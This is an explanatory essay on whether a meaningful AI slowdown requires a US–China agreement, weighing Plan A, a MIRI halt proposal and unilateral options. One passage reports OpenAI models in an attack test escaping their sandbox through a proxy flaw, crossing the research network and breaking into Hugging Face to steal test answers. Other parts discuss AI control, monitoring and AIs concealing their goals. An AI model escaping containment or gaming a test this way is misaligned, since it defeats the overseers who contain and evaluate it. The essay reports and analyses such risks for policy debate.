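# Does a Meaningful Global AI Slowdown Require an Agreement Between Great Powers?

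## What is being asked, and why it became urgent in 2026

An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable AI systems improve. A company can slow itself down, and a government can make the companies under its laws do so. Slowing the whole world is harder because the United States and China, which are rivals, build nearly all of the most capable systems, and if one holds back, the other may carry on. The question is whether a slowdown big enough to matter therefore requires an agreement between the two, meaning an explicit commitment by both governments to limit AI development, though not necessarily a ratified treaty.

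### Frontier AI and how it improves

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those that companies use internally but have not released. Companies train these systems by running a very large neural network on text and practice tasks and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Training requires compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The same chips later run the finished system for its users, which engineers call inference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute, which has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip). One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

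A company that is behind can gain part of the leader's progress at lower cost through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation makes a lead hard to keep, but it also means that a follower loses a source of progress when the leader stops producing better models.

Researchers worry most about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise of speeding up a program that trains a small AI. The May 2025 model made the program about 3 times faster, and the April 2026 model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

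Choosing what to work on remained harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human's choice 64 percent of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. When the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. So by mid-2026 Claude carried out most of the work, but people still supplied much of the judgement about what to do.

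If AI systems could do all of it, each generation would speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The fear is that progress would then outrun alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Anthropic said that it had not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement might never happen. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes detailed forecasts, uses an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder: AI so good at software engineering that a company would sooner fire all its human engineers than give it up. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, gives team members' median estimates for that milestone, which range from 2027 to 2030. All of these team members want aggressive slowing by the time it arrives.

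### Why the United States and China

The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In August 2026, Dror Poleg charted Epoch's data on notable models and found that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. His figures cover only selected models, but no obvious third contender is missing.

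Other countries still matter, Taiwan most of all, because they supply the parts. But none of them seems able to take the lead in AI if the United States and China both slowed down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, concluded that a worldwide body is unnecessary at the start and that the two countries "seem like all you'd need to begin with".

### Three kinds of slowdown and three sizes of delay

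People use the word "slowdown" for policies that have little in common. The mildest would let AI systems keep improving, but more slowly. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. It also suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

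A temporary halt goes further and stops frontier capabilities from improving. The same group would enforce one by making companies devote all their compute to outside customers, and sees it as a stopgap. Some small gains would continue even then, because engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

A moratorium is a halt that lasts for many years or has no end date. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at practically everything. The Future of Life Institute launched the letter in 2025, and more than 50,000 people signed it.

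Many documents from 2026 use "pacing" for all of these. The vagueness helps when people are collecting signatures but is less useful afterwards, when someone who wants a speed limit ends up defending a moratorium.

A slowdown delays when the world reaches a given level of AI. A one-year halt and two years at half speed both delay it by one year. The delay that matters is global, and the world reaches a capability when the first country does. Suppose, with invented dates, that American companies would build some system in January 2028 and Chinese companies in September 2028. If the United States holds back for three years and China carries on unaffected, the global delay is eight months. It is longer only if China slows too, whether by choice, under pressure, or because its companies had been relying on American models.

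Three sizes of delay come up again and again in this debate, and arguments that are sound for one often fail for another.

- Months. A short government order might buy this much. A single company's pause may buy the world nothing at all if a competitor is close behind.
- About a year. The AI Futures Project thinks that this is the most the United States could buy by itself, unless China also chose to regulate.
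- A decade. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors offer it as a recommendation and not as a prediction.

### What "requires" can mean

The word "requires" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it would mean that no slowdown is possible without an agreement. That is false, because both governments could separately decide to regulate AI strictly for their own domestic reasons, and AI development would slow worldwide even if they never communicated.

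Most people who say an agreement is required mean that it is necessary in practice, given how companies and governments behave. Anthropic made such a claim in June, when it wrote that a "meaningful slowdown or pause" would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. A pause by one developer, it said, "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less. That is plausible for one company, but it does not settle whether one country could achieve a meaningful slowdown alone, because a government can bind all the companies on its territory at once, and if that country is ahead, the nearest unrestrained competitor may be many months behind.

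The weakest claim is that an agreement would be preferable but not necessary. The AI Futures Project takes this view of a short slowdown. It would prefer to coordinate with China but would have the United States slow down regardless. For delays of several years or more, the group comes close to treating an agreement as necessary in practice, because it expects that one country acting alone could sustain a slowdown for only about a year. Whether an agreement is needed therefore depends on how long the slowdown is meant to last.

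### Routes to a global slowdown

One country can slow down alone, which is called a unilateral slowdown. In practice this means the United States, because a country that is behind does not set the frontier. The delay lasts as long as the American lead over China, measured in months of progress between the two countries' best systems. It probably lasts somewhat longer, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

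A coalition of countries could also act without China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on verification, meaning ways for one party to check what another is doing. A coalition that included the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment would have much more leverage than guidelines alone provide.

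In tacit reciprocity, one side shows restraint and the other matches it without promising anything. The AI Futures Project thinks that China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI development to be safe, and that this mutual restraint might lead to an explicit agreement.

Coercion means slowing a rival without its consent, by denying it chips, blocking distillation or, at the extreme, sabotage. Sabotage is Plan B in the scenario *AI 2040*, according to a summary published by the Japanese company Timewell. Some of these measures already have support as ways to gain an advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese government, and the programmer Simon Willison notes that the company has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". But anything that lengthens the lead also lengthens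 the time for which the leader could slow down without being overtaken.

The last route is an explicit agreement. It is the only one that requires both governments to commit themselves and would give either the right to demand inspections. The routes can also be taken in sequence. For example, the AI Futures Project would start with domestic rules and then try to extend them abroad.

### How the question came to a head

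Until 2026, calls for a slowdown came mostly from academics, AI sceptics and local opponents of data centres. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces how these calls spread to AI companies. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

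On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion into its servers from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models involved as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately weakened their safeguards for it. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a proxy server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that proxy and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and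 took the answers from a production database.

OpenAI says the models were "hyperfocused" on passing the test, so the episode is poor evidence that they wanted anything more, but much better evidence about containment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

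The incident was not international, and nobody needed a treaty to respond to it. OpenAI locked the unreleased model away and accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had paused model training. In Congress, two representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models on a government order. The pause did not stop progress at the frontier for long, as OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September.

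On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request was that the US government support international work on the technical tools and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gave this as one reason so many people could sign, since they did not have to agree on whether it was time to slow down.

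More than 1,100 employees had signed at launch and more than 1,300 by early August, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The signatories included many senior people but were a minority of staff, at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, according to an early count that Mowshowitz reproduces. They did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because having a plan was better than panicking. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained instead that the wording played down a danger to human survival.

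The statement is more careful about whether one country can act alone than much of the coverage is. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The Decoder turned this into the argument that "no single company or country can slow things down alone", which is a stronger claim. Competitive pressure explains why unilateral slowdowns are rare, but not what would happen if a government slowed down anyway. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both hold back than if both defect. That may well describe the companies. Applying it to the two governments assumes that each would rather race even if it knew the other had stopped, which nobody has shown.

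Calls for a slowdown grew more direct in the autumn. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026), and Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slowdown. Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. None of these measures limits what either country may build. Trump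 had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

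## The case that only an agreement buys enough time

The case for an agreement compares how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely with how long one country could hold back before a rival caught up. If safety work needs several years and the rival needs only one, the leading country cannot buy enough time by itself. In steps, the argument is:

1. Learning to build superintelligence safely will take several years longer than AI companies would need to build it at full speed.
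2. If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers would reach the American level within about a year.
3. The United States would then have to speed up again or let China go ahead, and either way the global delay would end.
4. China will not hold back for years without an American commitment that it can check.
5. So a delay of several years requires limits that bind both countries.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. The argument covers only delays of several years. Someone could accept it and still think the United States could gain a useful six months by acting alone.

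People with quite different fears can accept the argument that only an agreement buys enough time. Those who fear losing control of AI care little about who builds an uncontrollable system, so for them a unilateral slowdown fails when China builds one instead. Those who fear Chinese power would object earlier, when China catches up.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States would gain around six months by pausing alone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. By the same reasoning, they think a deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. So they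 think an agreement between the two powers is necessary but not sufficient.

The claim that safety work needs several years has weaker support. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, gave several reasons for it. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it, so developers would not get the quick feedback that lets them fix ordinary faults. They would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Safety measures also take time to add. Kokotajlo guessed that the work would take more than a year, and he doubted that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research.

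These are reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't show how many years it would take, and Scher and colleagues have no estimate either. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially or might not be enough, and they argue for preparing to halt for decades because of that uncertainty. Governments that have arranged a long halt can always end it early. Scher and colleagues also list problems that would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, and they expect world leaders to want years or longer to deal with them.

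### Plan A: slowing down together

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed account of how an agreement could buy a decade, and calls its recommended course Plan A. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the American government makes good decisions, while every other country behaves as it realistically would, including by cheating when that benefits it. The authors therefore had to justify China's response but not America's.

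*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) recounts the story year by year. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. By then a series of alarming incidents has convinced the government that it cannot control events while the race continues. But analysts keep warning that a unilateral slowdown would give China a dangerous advantage. In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts.

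In *AI 2040 Plan A*, China has two kinds of reason to accept a deal. It shares the American worries about social disruption, lost jobs and AI that nobody controls. It is also well behind the United States in capabilities, the American advantage in compute will widen the gap, and Chinese leaders fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. A deal that keeps the two countries level would therefore benefit China. By the same logic, the most likely opponents are the people who would gain power without a deal, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors as expecting "strong opposition" from the leading AI companies.

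In its first year, the agreement relies on crude measures. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, but companies may keep running existing models on machines fitted with devices that check for training. Most other countries join by the end of the year, and the members become known as the Consortium.

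Research starts again in 2030 under four principles:

- **Buy time.** The Consortium slows AI development whenever it needs to in order to be highly confident of safety. In particular, it prohibits the rapid improvement that would follow if AI systems took over AI research and ran it at full speed.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that competitors and outside auditors can spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties. Customers' use of AI stays private. Companies also keep their models' weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) to themselves, because a covert project could use them to catch up quickly.
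- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier. Kokotajlo regards this as a result of the first two principles, since companies that may not race ahead and have to publish their methods will not stay ahead for long.
- **Reversibility.** If the agreement breaks down, the world should return to roughly where it was before.

Reversibility is meant to address a problem that the other principles create. The world keeps building chips during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, Kokotajlo says, the race would restart with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute and go faster than if there had never been a deal. The Consortium therefore steers companies towards improving their models with larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

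It also provides for "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the new data centres would be destroyed if the deal ended. China would build its new centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where each would be exposed to the rival's forces. If the deal collapsed, America and Canada would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

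From 2030 to 2035, companies build more capable models under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and everyone can check what the others are doing. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the ceiling stops rising.

The authors chose that level because they think AI as capable as top human experts would be very useful and people could still contain it. Their safety case depends mainly on control, which means keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if its goals are wrong. The AIs work inside heavily guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The authors do not expect this to contain a superintelligence. Meanwhile, enormous numbers of these expert-level AIs work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a billion of them, each thinking a hundred times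 as fast as a person, could plausibly solve it in a few years, provided they were not deceiving anyone.

By 2040 regulators trust the best AIs enough to loosen the limits, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins, ten years later than it would have without the agreement. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely.

Life would still change quickly during this decade. The paper's model has the American economy growing by about 50 percent in 2032, and only 8 percent of Americans having jobs by 2036 or 2037. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called such growth close to "science fantasy". The argument that an agreement is necessary does not depend on these forecasts, but they affect how attractive the deal looks, because a slowdown would be much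 easier to accept if it still made everyone rich.

### The MIRI agreement: stopping together

Scher and colleagues published their proposal in November 2025, eight months before *AI 2040*. Their proposal also starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, whose governments would be the first members of an Executive Council. Other countries could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

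The agreement would restrict training runs according to the total number of calculations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

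These limits would have prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴, though neither was the most capable model of its time. The limits are this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

Limits on training alone would not hold for long, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. Some advances are much bigger than a normal year's progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by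 a factor of about seven.

The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the limits harder to verify. It would not restrict narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The authors acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the halt last. They think governments could enforce the ban through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

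The coalition would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside it. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first impose sanctions, then disrupt the work by whatever other means they had. So this agreement includes coercion, but the two leading powers would use it together against other countries.

The paper says the political will to sign all this at once did not exist, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as leaders become more worried, which is how arms control has usually developed. But it also gives strong reasons not to wait. Once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments also have to control how people use that AI. Anthropic's models were already writing most of the company's code by mid-2026, so a halt signed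 now would probably need at least some of those extra controls.

The numbers are also dated. If algorithms kept improving at the rate the authors cite, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2026 achieves about what 3 × 10²⁴ did when they wrote, which is not far short of DeepSeek-R1. The authors expected this and say governments could change the limits during negotiations or afterwards. Unless governments do so, each year of staged entry weakens the limits.

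### Whether to start again

Plan A also begins with a halt, so the two proposals differ mainly on when training should resume. Under Plan A, it resumes after about a year. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until the danger had passed. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include an alignment research field with a years-long record of success and an internationally monitored project to build the AI.

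The AI Futures Project wants to restart early mainly because no agreement lasts forever. The START treaties between the United States and Russia collapsed after about thirty years. If a halt collapsed after a decade in which nobody had been able to study more capable AIs, developers would resume the race knowing less about safety than under Plan A. Covert projects would also have had longer to work, and cheaper training would have made them harder to find. The group is still sympathetic to a long halt, which *AI 2040* calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group as saying that people should prefer Plan S if they think that the deal is stable and that more capable AIs would either not help much with safety or add more risk than they removed.

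The MIRI authors doubt that more capable AIs would be safe helpers. The first ones might be too weak to solve the alignment problem, and those strong enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build. Kokotajlo's point about hidden failures adds to this problem for his own plan, because an AI that can conceal its goals can also produce alignment research that looks good but isn't. Plan A relies on control and on AIs checking one another to catch such research, but even in the scenario those methods start to reach their limits after 2035.

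Another drawback of controlled scaling is that it involves a build-up of compute that a halt does not need. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, notes that compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A and another hundredfold by 2040. This could help safety research, but it would also make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress much faster if the deal broke down. Avoiding that would depend on whether the two governments really would destroy their data centres.

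Both proposals require an agreement, which would have to last for decades under a long halt and about eleven years under Plan A. Eleven years is much easier to imagine, and some arms control agreements have lasted longer. But Plan A requires the two governments to cooperate more closely while it lasts, because they have to keep deciding together what to allow.

### Who would decide

Plan A includes detailed arrangements for monitoring and destroying compute, but the blogger 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that it includes almost nothing on how governments would settle a disagreement before anyone resorted to destroying compute. When governments in the scenario argue over a training method, the outcome depends on what "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. In 1a3orn's view, this is just the exercise of power with better information. International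 agreements normally narrow what countries can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes does.

The gap matters because each country would be giving its main rival the ability to wreck a growing part of its economy. Before agreeing to that, a government would want to know what would stop a dispute from ending in the destruction of its data centres. 1a3orn also doubts that a procedure could simply be added later. Any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want other countries to cast the deciding vote.

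One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design. The author also thought that open research and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to improvise everything else case by case.

1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from joining at all. The danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, whereas the danger of giving a rival this power is definite. In nuclear deterrence, radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but the only warning of an AI takeover might come from experts who disagree with one another. Each government would therefore suspect that the other might use the threat for another purpose. China, for example, might calculate that it would gain if both countries lost their AI chips, because it depended on them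 less than the United States did.

1a3orn's objection is stronger than the reply, which addresses only whether the arrangement would be better than the status quo. Governments could still all refuse to sign an arrangement that is better. But the objection is to the design of Plan A, and it doesn't refute the argument that a long slowdown requires an agreement. If that argument is right and nobody can design an agreement that governments would accept, there will be no long slowdown.

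The objection applies less to a halt, because a fixed limit stays in force until somebody changes it, while a rising ceiling needs a new joint decision for each increase. This advantage is only partial, since the MIRI limits would have to be lowered if algorithms kept improving, and a two-member council can deadlock.

### Where the argument could fail

The premise about time could be wrong in two ways. First, superintelligence may not be close, in which case safety work would have the years it needs without a slowdown or a deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the loudest objection to the plan and in some ways the best. It has become harder to maintain as AI has taken over more of the work of AI research. Second, safety work may take less time than Kokotajlo expects. If six extra months were enough, the American lead might be long enough for the United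 States to slow down without China's consent.

The premises about China are more doubtful, and two of them conflict. The smaller the American lead, the less time the United States can buy alone and the more it needs an agreement. But *AI 2040* expects China to accept largely because it is far enough behind to be frightened. 1a3orn puts the lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that this would frighten China, which is ahead in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, into one of the most invasive deals in history. The scenario's author conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would be significantly weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want one.

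Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection, so fear of falling behind may not be the right motive to consider. That preference would make an agreement harder to get but no less necessary. If China instead chose to slow down for its own reasons, the fourth premise would be false, and a long delay could happen without any commitment.

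The premise that China would catch up within about a year also assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. In the July interview, Kokotajlo said that Chinese progress largely depends on American advances. He now thinks domestic rules should come before the deal, whereas Plan A puts the deal first.

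## The case that the leading country can slow the world by itself for a while

Rules that applied only to American companies would slow AI development worldwide, even without China's agreement, because those companies build the most capable systems. Supporters of this approach have in mind a delay of months to about a year.

The delay lasts until a follower catches up. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than its current lag, because Chinese companies now distil American models and borrow American methods.

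The United States could also reverse its slowdown if China were about to overtake it. The government could lift the limits, and companies could move chips from serving customers back to research. But to act in time, Washington would have to know how good China's unreleased models were.

American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign state, so if they race to build a very capable model, China might steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while hurrying to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. That is possible, but only if companies use the time to improve security.

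### Four ways to limit American companies

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means." In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made one of the more detailed attempts to define a slowdown, spending about a week on four options. It would start with the simplest and move towards the harder ones, choosing either the second or the third along the way.

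The simplest option is the temporary halt, which would also cover models that companies keep to themselves. Any chips not needed to serve outside customers would stand idle. Auditors would have little to dispute, since any frontier training run would be a breach. A company could still prepare for the restart by generating and saving training data in advance. The group thinks the government could order this halt with almost no preparation.

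Under the second option, companies would devote 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, and could continue training on the remaining 5 percent. Independent auditors with about as much access as a trusted employee would check how companies used their chips. The obvious way to cheat would be to disguise research as customer use. An outside firm could pose as a customer, use the model to produce training data and send the best of it back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

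The safety share is harder to police. A lot of research makes models both safer and more capable, and the company knows much better than the regulator which it is doing. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used its safety share to improve its models would be using its own resources to help its competitors. But companies won't want to run safety experiments on their production code if they have to publish it, which may make the research less useful. The group would start with a share of about 5 percent, let auditors approve exceptions, and raise the share once the system seemed to work.

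Whether a minimum for safety research slows AI progress also depends on where the compute comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. They arrive later only if it comes from capability research. Most of the delay in the second option therefore comes from leaving only 5 percent of compute for capability research.

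In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed this option further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each one by whether it helps make models more capable, and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. From January 2027, capability research could use at most 15 percent of compute. They estimate that this would gain about a year. They think that is probably too little time, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or a long halt.

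The main way to cheat would be to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that this would defeat nearly any limit on AI research, including limits that aren't based on compute. Audited accounts of how compute is used are therefore useful whichever option a government chooses.

The third option is the nine-month age limit on the models that companies use for AI research. Auditors would check whether each model's work counted as AI research. Companies could abuse any exemptions for safety research and testing by relabeling other work, so the group would drop the exemptions if this proved too easy.

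In practice, it is hard to establish how old a model is. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The waiting period would start when the auditor receives the hash, and until it ended the company could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90.

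An age limit has the most effect when AI is greatly speeding up AI research, because that is when a nine-month-old model is furthest behind the newest ones. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen therefore lose little by accepting the limit. The public would also probably get new models before companies could use them to build the next ones, whereas now companies use them first.

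The fourth option limits risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would set a ceiling on the average estimate. The group gives the example of a 1 percent existential risk per month. It admits that this is an enormous risk to allow, compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that the American aviation regulator permits, but it still thinks companies might find 1 percent extremely difficult to achieve.

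In August the group considered a risk ceiling the best of the four options if a government could run it well. Unlike a limit on compute, it would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates of risk. A government could also press them to punish a company it disliked, and their bias would be hard to prove.

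By the end of November the group was arguing against this approach for now. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to make contestable judgements under heavy pressure to approve models, and companies would probably carry on as before with the assessors' approval. Westover would rather start with a crude rule, such as a six-month age limit on the models used for AI research or a tight cap on the compute used for that research.

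The crude options may be the best ones available to a country acting alone, because its slowdown can last only about a year, which leaves little time to build a new profession of risk assessors.

Because the time available is short, when to start also matters. A fixed cap on compute gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research, which is a reason to save the lead. But if a government waits for the Automated Coder, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees the coder has arrived. The group's members disagree about whether to slow aggressively now, but they all want a moderate trial.

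### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive wants something milder. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second is the Hugging Face intrusion. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

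Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from the models they have, and that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain less than two years by acting alone.

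His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its competitors.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
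3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would keep the export controls on chips in place.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026) was more critical in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and noting that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. This is a good reason not to let the leading company set limits on the pace of AI development, but a weaker objection to having limits at all.

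In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

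The part most likely to slow anything is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. This is the AI Futures Project's third option with a much shorter wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by only about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

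Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a deal and, if the talks failed, resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

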